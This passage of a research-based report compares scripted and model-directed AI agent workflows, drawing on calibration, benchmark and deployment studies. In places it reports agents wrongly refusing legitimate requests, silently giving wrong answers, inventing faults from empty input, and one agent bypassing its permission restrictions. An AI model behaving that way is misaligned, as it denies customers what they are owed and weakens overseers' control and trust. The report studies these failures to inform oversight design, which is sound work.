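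Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol an easy quiz about charts. The model's average stated confidence was 97.9%, and it got 97.1% right. On questions about a folder of financial documents, its average confidence was 98.5%, but it got only 82.9% right. It correctly answered every question that took two linked look-ups, but only two-thirds of those that took five. With a 5% threshold, most of the wrong answers would probably have gone out without review. This was a small study by one author at a company, with 41 questions asked three times each, and his own audit found that some of its conclusions depended on how the answers were graded. Still, the drop in accuracy with more look-ups fits what one would expect of a workflow whose later steps build on earlier ones.

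The closest experiment to a branch point is *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, which had 16 systems audit 750 clinical cases. Each system read a patient's record and answered a question, such as whether the patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a scan. It could answer yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous. It also stated its confidence, and cases where that confidence fell below a threshold would go to a clinician. The researchers set each system's threshold on half of the cases, aiming to get at least 76% of the final decisions right, and tested it on the other half.

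| System | Right without review | Right in its most confident half | Share sent to a person to reach the 76% target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 83.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 83.7% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 79.2% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 74.5% | 100% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review because its confidence scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. A system's accuracy did not predict how well its scores did this. Across all 16 systems, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one between 56% and 71% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

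Even the best systems were wrong in about 16% of the cases they were most confident about, more than three times the refund rule's 5% threshold. Even to reach the modest 85% target, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a person, partly because Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right only 90% of the time. However, clinical audits are much harder than most refund requests, and these systems chose their own look-ups, so a narrow workflow step may well do better.

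Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the two best scores on ConfidenceBench, but in the clinical audits its confidence values were the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. It used only five different values there, which left few thresholds to choose from. A shop therefore can't rely on a published calibration score when it picks a model. It has to measure calibration on its own messages, and again whenever it changes the model.

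A model assigns probabilities to the words it might write next, and *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that a measure of their spread separates right from wrong answers substantially better than the model's stated confidence does. But as ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out, companies that sell access to leading models often don't provide these probabilities.

### Adding a "none of these" exit

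Even perfect calibration might not help with the exchange request, because a model can be quite sure that "not eligible" is the best of three bad options. The obvious remedy is to add a fourth exit, "none of these", that sends the request to the clerk.

Researchers have tried several ways to let a language model label a message "out of scope". *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) gives three open models a list of categories and a definition of "out of scope". *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) saves money by using a small classifier first and calling a language model only if the classifier is uncertain. The language model then picks one of the most likely categories or "out of scope". However, if the classifier confidently puts a message in the wrong category, the message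 never reaches the language model.

The same paper trains the language model on messages whose known category has been left out of the list, with "out of scope" as the right answer. A shop could test step 3 in a similar way by removing "refund due" from the list, running a few hundred old refund messages through the step, and counting how often the model returns "none of these". Real exceptions may be harder for the model to recognize, because they often resemble one of the listed categories.

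Some evidence suggests that models recognise questions they can't answer. A quarter of the questions in ConfidenceBench were impossible to answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. On these, the models mostly stated 25% confidence, which is correct for a guess. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because an exchange request is clear and is only missing from the list. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test with many kinds of unanswerable questions, which found that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining.

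In the clinical audits, the correct answer in 150 of the 750 cases was that the data were missing or the case was medically ambiguous. If the designers had allowed only yes and no exits, a fifth of the cases would have had no right answer. Chatrath and colleagues keep these answers separate from escalation, because a correct "not enough data" completes the task and needn't go to a clinician. The refund workflow has an exit for missing data but none for a case that remains unclear even with complete data.

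The model will also send some ordinary cases to an extra exit. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 messages are exceptions, and the model sends 14 of them to "none of these", along with 3% of the 980 ordinary messages. The clerk then gets about 43 messages, about 29 of them ordinary. Reading them at 4 dollars each costs 172 dollars. If each mistake would have cost the shop 80 dollars, catching the 14 exceptions saves 1,120 dollars. If each would have cost only 10 dollars, it saves 140 dollars, which is less than the cost of reading the messages.

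### Checking the choice

A second model can compare the label with the customer's message and send mismatches to the clerk. It needs the original message, because if it is given only "cracked lid", it will approve the refund for the dropped kettle. Text that steers the first model may also steer the second.

Models have become more usable as checkers. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models as judges of other texts and found that the newer generation's judgments matched their stated confidence better. The improvement appeared under the paper's own prompts, so it might not appear under others. The result also doesn't establish that two models make mistakes on different messages, which the shop needs. The shop can test this by giving the checker cases that the first model got wrong and counting how many it approves.

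Another option is to run the same model several times on each message. Suppose a message is so unclear that the model picks the wrong label in 30% of calls, and the calls are independent. Three calls all agree with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 37%, so they disagree 63% of the time. For an easy message that the model gets wrong in 1% of calls, the three calls disagree only about 3% of the time. Disagreement is a reasonable sign of a hard case, but checking for it this way triples the price per message.

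But if the model misreads a message the same way every time, the three calls will agree and the workflow will pay or refuse with no warning. The model is likely to misread the exchange request this way. Repeating step 3 also can't correct a wrong order number from step 1.

### Rules on amounts

The 100-dollar rule sends every larger refund to a manager, however confident the model is. If a wrong payment costs the shop the full amount and a review costs 4 dollars, reviewing a 100-dollar refund is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 4%, and the threshold is lower for larger refunds. For a model that is wrong about 5% of the time, 100 dollars is therefore a sensible limit.

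Code enforces such limits well. On TravelPlanner, Qiu and colleagues count 11 rule violations by their scripted workflow and 275 by ATLAS. The workflow had no violations for four types of rule that its code enforced. However, the count seems to leave out much of what users asked for, and the workflow did far worse on those requests.

A limit on payments protects the shop's money but not customers whom the workflow wrongly refuses. If the model labels the claim for a faulty 240-dollar coffee machine "not eligible", the workflow declines it without checking the amount, and no manager sees it. The shop could apply the 100-dollar rule to refusals too, at a cost of 4 dollars for each large claim it turns down.

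## Experiments that compare scripted and model-directed systems

A script fails on cases its designers didn't list, but a model-directed agent can skip a check or lose track of which step it is on. The fairest test gives both systems the same model and tasks, and few researchers have run one. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026), a study of translating old business programs into a newer language, states that it is still unclear whether model control brings measurable benefits when everything else stays the same.

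### A trip planner written as code

Qiu and colleagues made one of the more direct comparisons, on the TravelPlanner benchmark. In their approach, an expert either writes the procedure as a program or describes it in ordinary language and corrects a model's draft of the program. The programs are short, at 87 lines for a workflow that handles leave requests and 332 for the Java diagnosis. The Java workflow calls the model only twice, once to explain the likely cause of the fault and once to suggest a fix. In the trip planner, the code filters the search results to remove restaurants the traveller has already visited, and the model picks from the rest.

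A plan passes only if it satisfies all the common-sense rules and everything the user asked for. With Claude Sonnet 4 in every system, the scripted planner passed 35.56% of tasks, ATLAS 18.00% and ReAct 10.40%. ReAct is a simple, common design in which the model alternates between writing out its reasoning and acting. Three other designs without a script passed between 6% and about 12%. The script's lead again came from the common-sense rules: 54.44% of its plans satisfied all of them, compared with 31.00% of ATLAS's.

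The reported figures are not quite consistent. Qiu and colleagues describe a test on 1,000 tasks, averaged over three runs, but no whole number of passes out of 3,000 gives 35.56%. A score of 64 out of 180 does, and TravelPlanner's smaller validation set has 180 tasks. ATLAS's 18.00% can't come from 180 tasks, so the two systems may have been tested on different tasks. The count of 11 violated common-sense rules also looks wrong, because even with only 180 tasks, 82 of the scripted plans would have broken at least one. The script probably helps, since the scripted system also did better in the smaller test where every system received the same rules, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

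Longer trips were harder for every system. The script's pass rate fell from 52.1% on three-day trips to 24.6% on seven-day trips, and ATLAS's fell from 22.3% to 7.8%. The script's pass rate was 2.3 times ATLAS's on three-day trips and 3.2 times on seven-day trips, which fits Qiu and colleagues' conclusion that the script's advantage grows with complexity. The gap in percentage points, however, shrank from 30 to 17.

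The script's lead was smaller on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The script completed 97.0% of 134 tasks, compared with 91.0% for ReAct and 95.5% for designs that could try up to three times. The script also solved 17 of 30 simulated science experiments and ReAct solved 13, but 30 experiments are too few for a firm conclusion.

Qiu and colleagues also removed individual checks from their two diagnostic workflows. One check stops the Java workflow if the analysis of the program's memory finds nothing to investigate. Without it, the model received an empty input and invented a memory leak. Without a similar check in the Android workflow, the system attributed the problem to a file that didn't exist. Each demonstration covers a single case, but they show that scripted checks are useful for stopping a workflow when the model would continue with worthless input. An engineer still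 reviews every draft report. In the Java workflow, engineers accept about 60% of drafts unchanged and another 30% after a small edit, and the remaining 10% or so need more work.

### Following a written procedure

Many office procedures require staff to refuse some requests. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulate a bank, a library, a health service and other offices in *AgentOrca*, a benchmark they later revised and renamed *SOPBench*. The agent's prompt contains the rules, such as a requirement to check that a vehicle has valid insurance before renewing its registration. A second copy of each office enforces the same rules in code and produces the correct answers used for grading.

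A run passes if the agent broke no rule, left the database in the same state as the coded copy, and made every required check before acting. An agent that guesses correctly without checking therefore fails. Some simulated users press the agent to ignore a rule. In the first results, now outdated, GPT-4o passed 69% of the 663 tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 49%.

The benchmark's answer key is a script, and a workflow that ran the same code would follow the rules perfectly once it had parsed the request correctly. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how much accuracy a model loses by following the rules as text instead of running them as code.

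*Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used 125 of the bank tasks. The agent should do what the customer asks in 39 of them and refuse in the other 86. The best official systems passed 82.4% of the tasks. One of these, OpenAI's o4-mini, refused correctly in 78 of the 86 cases but succeeded in only 25 of the other 39. GPT-4o reached the same total with 73 correct refusals and 30 successes on the other tasks. If refusals count as the exceptions, both models did worse on the ordinary cases.

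Yu and colleagues then tested a design between a prompt and a script. Their program tracks the current step and shows the model only that step, but doesn't block any action. With this program, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a low-cost model, passed 92.8% of cases. It refused every request it should have refused, so all nine failures were requests it should have carried out. Those nine were almost a quarter of the valid requests, and a bank that counted only forbidden transactions would miss them.

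The 92.8% score leaves out nine tasks that no earlier system had passed. For some of them, Yu and colleagues traced the failures to faults in the simulated bank. If all nine count as failures, the score is 86.6%.

Amazon's *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) is a separate benchmark with almost the same name. It has 2,411 tasks based on procedures that experts wrote for 12 areas of business, such as registering patients and classifying dangerous goods. An agent succeeds if its final answer matches the answer key. Claude Opus 4 in a ReAct design had the highest average success rate, 72.4%. The best score on each procedure ranged from 58% for verifying a business to 100% for registering patients.

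Claude Opus 4 finished nearly every task, including the ones it got wrong. In the business verification procedure, the ReAct version finished every case but got only 31% right, which leaves 69% as silent errors.

Nandi and colleagues tested only model-directed agents, but one of their experiments is relevant to scripts, which give the model fewer possible actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 26 tools for labelling video but needed only six. When the researchers removed the other 20, its success rate rose from 20.8% to 37%, though most of the failures remained. A workflow gets the same benefit if each step has only the tools it needs.

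The number of branches seems to matter less than one might expect. A fraud procedure with 12 decision points had an average success rate of 84%, while the video procedure, which has only two, had an average of 28%. The video procedure also had longer instructions and many more tools, so Nandi and colleagues don't claim to know which feature caused the difference. Their benchmark has no separate score for exceptions.

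### Customers who leave the path

Shi, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured exceptions separately in *FlowAgent*. Their simulated customers change their minds halfway, skip or repeat steps, or answer a question with something unrelated. In a hospital booking, for example, a customer may choose one hospital and then switch to another.

In FlowAgent, the model chooses the next step, while code shows it which steps are available and rejects any step whose prerequisites have not been met. By this report's definitions, it is a model-directed agent with limits in code. The researchers compared it with ReAct agents that had the procedure only in their prompts. The table shows the share of conversations in which each agent, using GPT-4o, achieved the customer's main goals. The ReAct results are for the version whose prompt gave the procedure in ordinary language.

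| Set of conversations | Prompt only, ordinary | FlowAgent, ordinary | Prompt only, exceptions | FlowAgent, exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-house | 62.5% | 67.7% | 18.0% | 32.0% |
| STAR | 40.2% | 42.8% | 4.6% | 10.2% |
| SGD | 34.6% | 32.8% | 3.3% | 7.2% |

Shi and colleagues call FlowAgent's decline from 67.7% to 32.0% "slight", which is a strange description. They may have meant their measure of partial progress, which fell only from 85% to 75%. Still, the controls helped more when customers left the expected path than when they stayed on it, so limits in code can help when something unexpected happens.

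In conversations with exceptions, removing the controls also lowered success. On the in-house set, success fell from 57% to 56% without the code that rejects steps, and to 44% without both that code and the advice. Advice mattered more than rejection on two of the three sets, but less on SGD.

These results come from 2024 models, and another model judged the conversations. Shi and colleagues argue that fully hard-coded workflows are too rigid for such customers, but they didn't test one, so their results don't show whether a model-directed agent recovers better than a script.

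### Success on every run

An average success rate doesn't show whether the same tasks fail each time. Suppose two systems each get 80% of their refund decisions right. The first makes errors at random, at the same rate for every kind of request, while the second always gets some kinds right and the rest wrong. A supervisor who finds that the second system fails on every exchange request can send them all to a clerk. The first system is harder to predict because it may get a request right today and the same request wrong tomorrow.

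The measure that separates them is pass^k, the share of tasks that a system completes in every one of k runs. If it completes task i with probability p_i, and the runs are independent, then

pass^k = the average of p_i^k over all tasks.

For k = 1 this is the ordinary average. For k = 8 the first system scores 0.8^8, or about 17%, and the second still scores 80%. Any other system with an 80% average scores between these two.

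To estimate pass^k for one task, a tester runs the task n times, counts c successes, and divides the number of ways to choose k successful runs by the number of ways to choose any k runs. With six successes in eight runs, the estimate for k = 2 is 15/28, or about 54%.

Programmers often use a different measure, pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts works. The first system would score above 99.99% on it with eight attempts. This measure is reasonable for code, because a test can pick out the attempt that works, but it doesn't suit a shop's payments to customers, because each attempt sends money.

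Benchmarks in the τ-bench family, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop, suit this kind of testing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends these benchmarks because the agent must obey explicit rules, such as refund policies, and can fail in realistic ways. *τ²-Bench* (2025) adds telephone and internet support, where the customer must also take actions, and reports pass^k for different types of customer. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), the scoring for the airline and shop tasks requires the agent to leave the database in the right state and tell the customer everything essential.

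A script should do well on pass^k, because code takes the same path whenever it receives the same values. The model's answers inside the steps can still vary, so this needs testing. Qiu and colleagues averaged their TravelPlanner runs instead of counting the tasks that passed every time. They cite the small variation in the number of steps, ±0.7, as a sign of stability, but ReAct's was almost the same, at ±0.8. On the science experiments, they report 56.7% for a single run of their script and an average of 70.4% over three runs, with a spread of only 1.9 points. The two results seem unlikely to describe the same system, because the single run scored 13.7 points below the average.

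### The case for leaving the steps to the model

*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) argues that better models have made scripts unnecessary for conversations that follow a set procedure. The researchers put the whole procedure in the prompt and let the model keep track of its place in it. For comparison, they built an orchestrator with LangGraph, a programming framework for agents. The orchestrator tracked where the conversation was and gave instructions to the same model at every turn.

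Each design handled 200 conversations in each of three areas. Putting the procedure in the prompt reduced failures from 24% to 11.5% in travel booking, from 9% to 0.5% in technical support for Zoom, and from 17% to 5% in insurance claims. The insurance procedure had 55 steps, so the improvement wasn't limited to short procedures. In total, the orchestrator failed in 100 of 600 conversations and the simpler design failed in 34, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

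A plausible explanation for a result like this is that a model can handle interruptions more easily than a hard-coded workflow. A customer booking a hospital appointment may stop to ask about a medical condition and then return to the booking. Shi and colleagues point out that a hard-coded workflow needs many extra arrows to allow this. With 14 steps and five kinds of interruption, there could be 70 detours, each with a way back. A model given the whole procedure can answer the question and carry on.

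The benefit of handling exceptions well depends on how often they occur. Suppose a script gets 97% of ordinary cases and 10% of exceptions right, while a model-directed agent gets 60% of exceptions right. If 2% of cases are exceptions, the agent does better overall once it gets more than 96% of ordinary cases right. If 20% are exceptions, that threshold falls to 84.5%. An agent that is slightly worse at ordinary cases can therefore still be the better choice, and each improvement in models makes this more likely.

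The experiment's weak point is how it measured failure. A language model scored the conversations on five quality criteria. Such a judge can recognise a confused or unhelpful conversation, but comparing the final database with the correct one tests rule-following more directly. A shop might accept a few more clumsy replies if that meant it never paid 900 dollars without approval. The experiment also tested only one orchestrator design, which gave the model instructions. A workflow that checks the amount in code doesn't depend on the model following them.

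*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues for scripts without relying on scores. It reasons that loops, branches and stopping rules are correct only if the system carries them out exactly as specified, and that a language model can't guarantee this, however capable it becomes, because it samples its output from a range of possibilities.

This argument is right about guarantees, but many organisations could manage without one. If a model skipped the 100-dollar check once in a million runs, wrong labels in step 3 would cost the shop far more than skipped checks. The argument is strongest where a single breach would be very expensive, or where customers are trying to cause one.

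The choice between a scripted and a model-directed system needn't be permanent. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes a system in which agents first work out how to do a task, and software then turns proven paths from their logs into fixed workflows. This also saves money, because an agent-led run uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes), while a workflow with a few model calls uses 1,000 to 5,000. But it's hard to decide which paths are proven. If an agent has been wrongly refusing exchange requests and no one has complained, the log contains a path that always finishes, and turning it into a fixed workflow would make the error permanent.

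### Tests across model generations

Yu and colleagues found that stronger models gained more from their step-by-step program than weaker ones did. If scripts only made up for the weaknesses of earlier models, the weaker models should have gained the most. The table gives the share of the 125 bank tasks that each model passed with three versions of the same procedure: the benchmark's own prose, text laid out like a program, and that program shown one step at a time.

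| Model | Prose | Program-like text | One step at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 75.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.2% | 86.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81.6% | 81.6% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% | 86.4% | 92.8% |

The two weakest models, both from 2024, lost 14 and 26 points when they saw one step at a time instead of the whole program. Among the other four, only DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a gain too large to attribute to chance. But on a wider set of seven kinds of office, two strong models did better with the step-by-step version. With one model, the step-by-step version solved 58 tasks that the other version didn't, and the other version solved 19 that the step-by-step version didn't. With the second model, the counts were 75 and 31.

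The result is evidence against the idea that strong models don't benefit from outside help in tracking their progress. It doesn't show that scripts in general suit strong models best, because the model had to operate the tracking program itself by reporting when it started and finished each part, and weak models did this unreliably. In a workflow agent, the code moves to the next step by itself, which might well help a weak model.

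It also seems to conflict with the finding of Dennis and colleagues that a model does better with the whole procedure in view. A further test by Yu and colleagues may partly explain the difference. They gave the model the current step first, with the complete program below it. This produced much of the improvement in refusals, and hiding the rest of the program added only a little more. A designer can therefore mark the current step clearly without hiding the others. The two teams also used different measures, since one checked the database and the other rated the conversation.

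The trip planner's results are mixed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ATLAS passed 35% of tasks and the script 40%, a much smaller gap than with Claude Sonnet 4. This fits the view that an unscripted system can nearly match a script if it uses a suitable model. With GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, the script passed 34.1% and the best unscripted system reported passed 15.6%, but Qiu and colleagues didn't report a result for ATLAS, the script's strongest competitor.

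Newer models don't always do better in an existing system. In the ReAct design that Nandi and colleagues used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 65.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 68.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped to 63.3%. In their other design, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 scored almost the same. This supports IMDA's advice to review a system when its model changes, even if the new model is better at most things.

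In the first version of the benchmark, by Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025), the two designs had average success rates of only 27% and 48%. The best averages are now 68% and 72%, but the procedures and tasks have changed too, so the rise doesn't measure progress in models. None of these experiments includes the strongest models of autumn 2026, and much more capable models could change how the two designs compare.

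### Invented exceptions and nobody to ask

The researchers who built these benchmarks also designed the unexpected situations in them. For *AgentOrca*, Li and colleagues took each rule's conditions, varied which of them the customer met, and had a model write a case for each combination. The procedure therefore already provides for every refusal. This process can't produce a request that no rule mentions, such as one to swap a kettle for a cheaper one. The customers in FlowAgent are less predictable, but they still depart from the path in three ways that the researchers chose.

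Real records would help in comparing scripted and model-directed systems. *SOP-Maze*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues, has 397 test cases built from business data covering 23 procedures. Nandi and colleagues object that the collection lacks the tools and correct answers needed to test an agent on these procedures.

Another problem is that simulated customers make mistakes. *τ²-Bench* reports that people who checked the simulated customers' turns found the customers more reliable in telephone and internet support, where the simulation tightly limits what they can do. These limits make the scores more trustworthy, but they also make the simulated customers less like the real ones who cause exceptions.

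Few benchmarks include a person the agent can ask. In the bank tasks, the correct outcome is either to carry out the request or to refuse it, and there is no manager to consult. A measure of overall success can also penalise an agent for stopping instead of deciding a case. Suppose one agent finishes 100 cases and gets 70 right, while another finishes 80, gets 68 right and hands the remaining 20 to a clerk. The main score in *SOP-Bench* would rank the first agent higher, at 70% against 68%. But the first agent has issued 30 wrong decisions and the second 12. If the clerk decides at least three of the 20 cases correctly, the second agent and the clerk together also get more cases right than the first agent.

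## What deployed systems look like: interviews, a survey and 6,003 published workflows

Benchmarks rarely include a manager or a clerk, but a company that deploys an agent can add one at any step. Most companies keep the design of their systems private, so it is hard to find out how often they do this. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) put the question to developers. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 systems and ran an online survey that drew 306 valid responses. Of the systems in the survey, 86 were in production or in a pilot with real users.

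Most of these developers describe short, structured runs with frequent human input. A study of 6,003 published workflows found a human approval step in fewer than 3% of them. The two studies counted different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

### What developers say about their systems

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams use structured workflows, in which developers set the sequence of tasks beforehand. Only one team lets its agent explore freely. That agent updates old code to run on newer software. It works in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the real system, where automatic tests check its changes before they reach the real one.

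The teams told Pan and colleagues that they chose workflows to keep control and to let experts oversee the work. Many also limit what their agents can do. Six teams give their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates outages, writes bug reports and proposes fixes, but engineers have to carry them out. Another team gives its agent the same permissions as the employee using it. The team finds this hard to enforce because the agent can bypass the restrictions when its tools and documents have conflicting permissions.

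In the survey, 68% of deployed agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run at most four. Sixty people answered this question, so these percentages represent about 41 and 28 systems. The paper sometimes gives the limits as "fewer than 10" and "fewer than 5", but the answer options were "Ten or fewer" and "Four or fewer".

The question was how many steps the system can run before it requires the user's input, which is a much weaker condition than human review. A chatbot that answers a customer and then waits for the next question meets this condition, even if nobody at the company has checked the answer. The "user" can also be another program, as it was for about 8% of the 67 systems whose developers named their main users.

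The answers don't show whether a script or the model chooses the steps either. Pan and colleagues cite the 68% as evidence of "static workflows", but a model-directed agent with a limit of ten tool calls could also fall within that 68%. The interviews are better evidence on this point, because the researchers asked each team how its system was built.

Prototypes and research systems tend to run longer. When Pan and colleagues included them, more systems could run tens of steps or had no limit. They conclude that developers deliberately tighten the limits before production. That may be right, but the survey didn't follow any system over time, so the loosely controlled prototypes may also just never have reached production.

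Another widely quoted figure is that 74% of deployed agents rely on human evaluation. It comes from 31 answers, so 74% is 23 systems. Developers could tick any number of methods that gave them confidence in the quality of the output. The human methods included expert review, checking citations by hand, ratings from a crowd of reviewers, and red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail. A team that red-teamed its system once before launch therefore counts the same as a team whose experts read every output. According to the abstract, these teams "depend primarily on human evaluation", but the question didn't measure which method mattered most.

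Sixteen of the 31 systems use a language model as a judge, and 12 of those combine it with human evaluation. Thirteen use rule-based checks. With so few answers, chance alone could move the 74% by about 15 points in either direction, and the 68%, which is based on 60 answers, by about 12.

The interviews show more clearly what people do during runs. Typically the agent suggests an action and an expert approves it. Time is seldom an obstacle, since 15 of the 20 systems don't have to answer immediately, and some process requests in hourly or overnight batches. In seven of those 15, a person reviews the results without time pressure. The other five systems must respond in real time, and some of them converse with people, which leaves no time to ask a manager before each reply.

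### An insurance workflow

One of the interviewed teams automates much of the work that clinicians do to get an insurer's approval. The workflow looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The code fixes this order, but within each step a small model-directed agent decides how to proceed, such as which documents to read when reviewing medical necessity.

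A model then judges each response and gives it a confidence score. The workflow sends low-confidence responses to experts, who also check a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Another team, whose system assists cloud engineers and business staff, does the same. Every interviewed team that uses a model as a judge also has people review some of the output. The design combines the escalation rule with the supervisor's later checks. Pan and colleagues don't report the thresholds, the sample sizes or how many errors the experts found.

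Checking a random sample is more useful for measuring errors than for correcting them. Suppose a workflow settles 800 high-confidence cases a week and gets ten of them wrong, and an expert who recognises every error checks 5% of the cases. She sees 40 cases, which contain half an error on average, and in about 60% of weeks she finds none. If a model update then raises the error rate to 10%, her sample will contain about four errors on average, with only about a 1.5% chance of containing none. She would almost certainly notice the change within a week, although most of that week's 80 errors would still go uncorrected.

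The insurance team needs such a measurement because no automatic test can check whether a judgment about medical necessity was right. The team learns of mistakes later, through financial losses or delays to patients' approvals. It also had to build its own test cases because medical records aren't public. Pan and colleagues report that collecting and labelling such data takes months.

### Where the deployed systems fail

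The interviews show three recurring problems with reliability. The most common, at seven of the teams, is that the developers don't have tests for everything their system does. Experts review the output while the team builds a set of test cases from scratch. Strictly speaking, this is a gap in what the developers know about failures. Fifteen of the 20 teams have no set of tasks with known answers and rely instead on user feedback, monitoring, and comparing the results of giving different versions to different users.

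Five teams reported that errors become more frequent as tasks get more complex, especially when a system has to combine different kinds of data. They often respond by adding human verification. Accuracy also fell in Sánchez's experiment as questions required more linked look-ups.

Five teams also had trouble connecting their agents to older systems that have their own security and compliance rules. Some left out functions as a result, and others deployed the agent more narrowly than planned. For example, a shop whose old payment system can't make partial refunds might have to leave those requests to a clerk.

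These counts are the number of teams that mentioned a problem, not failure rates. They may be slightly low because Pan and colleagues merged some similar cases to protect the companies' identities.

A newer model can break a workflow even if it is better in general, because developers adjust their prompts, code and tests to the behavior of one model. For this reason, a team whose agent assists with software development keeps old models running beside the new ones. In the refund workflow, a new model might return "refund due once the kettle is returned" instead of "refund due". The code would reject this label, and an engineer would soon find out. A new model that applied the shop's rules a little more strictly would do more harm, because the code would accept its labels and more customers would be refused refunds.

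Developers also write many of their exceptions into prompts instead of adding branches. About half of the 33 survey respondents who gave a length said their prompts were under 500 tokens, but four reported more than 10,000. According to the interviews, long prompts often grow as developers add policy rules, safeguards and instructions for exceptions. Adding an instruction is quicker than changing the code, and the model can apply it to a case that nobody described exactly, but a prompt of 10,000 tokens is hard to test after each change.

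### Who took part

Pan and colleagues recruited interviewees first from teams they knew professionally, then through contacts and technical events. Most interviewed teams were in the Americas, with a few in Europe. Fifteen of the 20 systems came from large or well-established organisations. They distributed the survey through professional networks and through events and a course run by the University of California, Berkeley.

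The researchers looked for successful deployments, so they would have missed most abandoned projects. Teams could also talk to them only if company policy allowed it. A company whose unsupervised agent had gone badly wrong was probably less likely to volunteer, so the sample may overstate how much oversight is normal. The developers described their own systems, and no outsider checked the descriptions.

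Pan and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and present the results as qualitative evidence, not as estimates of how common each practice is. The study is also a year old. Ten of the interviewed teams used the leading models of the time, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, and developers may let stronger models run longer.

### What public templates contain

In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) examined workflows directly. The workflows came from n8n, an open-source platform where people build them by connecting blocks on a screen. Users can share a workflow as a public template, a file that lists its blocks, their settings and the connections between them. After removing duplicates and fragments, the researchers had 6,003 templates that use a language model, averaging about 17 working blocks each.

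Of the templates, 23% are straight chains. The rest branch, merge, loop or consist of several separate parts. In about 27% of the places where a model appears, ordinary logic comes directly before and after it, which is the most common arrangement. The model's main task is writing text in 31% of the templates, extracting information in 18% and classifying in 10%. In another 17% it plans or carries out multi-step tasks, so the collection includes model-directed agents as well as workflow agents in the strict sense.

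Only 1,829 of the templates (30%) use any of the platform's error-handling settings. These settings can retry a failed block, continue after an error, pass on an empty result, stop the run, or start a separate workflow to deal with the problem.

To find out how many of these settings deal with a model's output, Tang and colleagues traced the connections back from each block that had one until they reached a model, a tool or another error handler. They counted the setting only if they reached a model first. This left 684 templates, or 11% of the total.

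The method is cautious and probably misses some relevant cases. If the model in the refund workflow misreads an order number and the look-up fails, a later retry would count as handling a database problem, because the database step comes between the model and the retry. But even the 684 templates are protected only against errors the platform can detect, so a polite refusal to the customer with the cracked kettle would trigger none of these settings.

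Some of the settings can also make a failure harder to notice. Of the 5,383 blocks with error handling, 1,575 are set to pass on a result even when it is empty, while only 111 are set to stop the run with an error. Continuing is sometimes correct, since a search for duplicate invoices should normally find nothing. But the same setting on a failed order look-up would produce a silent error like the one the database outage caused in the refund workflow.

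### How the study counted approval gates

To find out where people are involved, Tang and colleagues marked the blocks that use a model, those that act on an outside service, and those that contain logic or human approval. They then followed the connections forwards from each model block for up to six steps. They counted a path as direct if it reached an outside action without passing through logic or human approval.

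A template can contain several paths, so the researchers gave each template a single class by priority. They classed it as human-gated if any path included a person, as logic-gated if no path included a person but at least one included logic, and as direct if all the paths they found were direct.

| Class | Templates | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person on at least one path | 167 | 2.78% |
| No person, but logic on at least one path | 2,509 | 41.80% |
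| Only direct paths | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No path found to an outside action | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No model block that the method could trace | 372 | 6.20% |

Under this rule, the whole refund workflow would count as human-gated because refunds over 100 dollars go through a manager, even though small refunds, refusals and requests for information go out without anyone seeing them. Each of the 167 templates has at least one approval gate, but some may act without approval on other paths.

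The rule can undercount direct action, though, because it classes a template with one direct path and one path through logic as logic-gated. At least 1,592 templates therefore have a direct path, and at most 4,268 do, which is the number with any path to an outside action. That is between 27% and 71% of all templates.

The term "logic-gated" can also overstate how much a workflow checks the model's output. The logic can check the amount, but it can also just turn the model's text into a table or decide whether to send a message by email or Slack, a workplace chat service. Formatting or routing the text would not stop a wrong answer.

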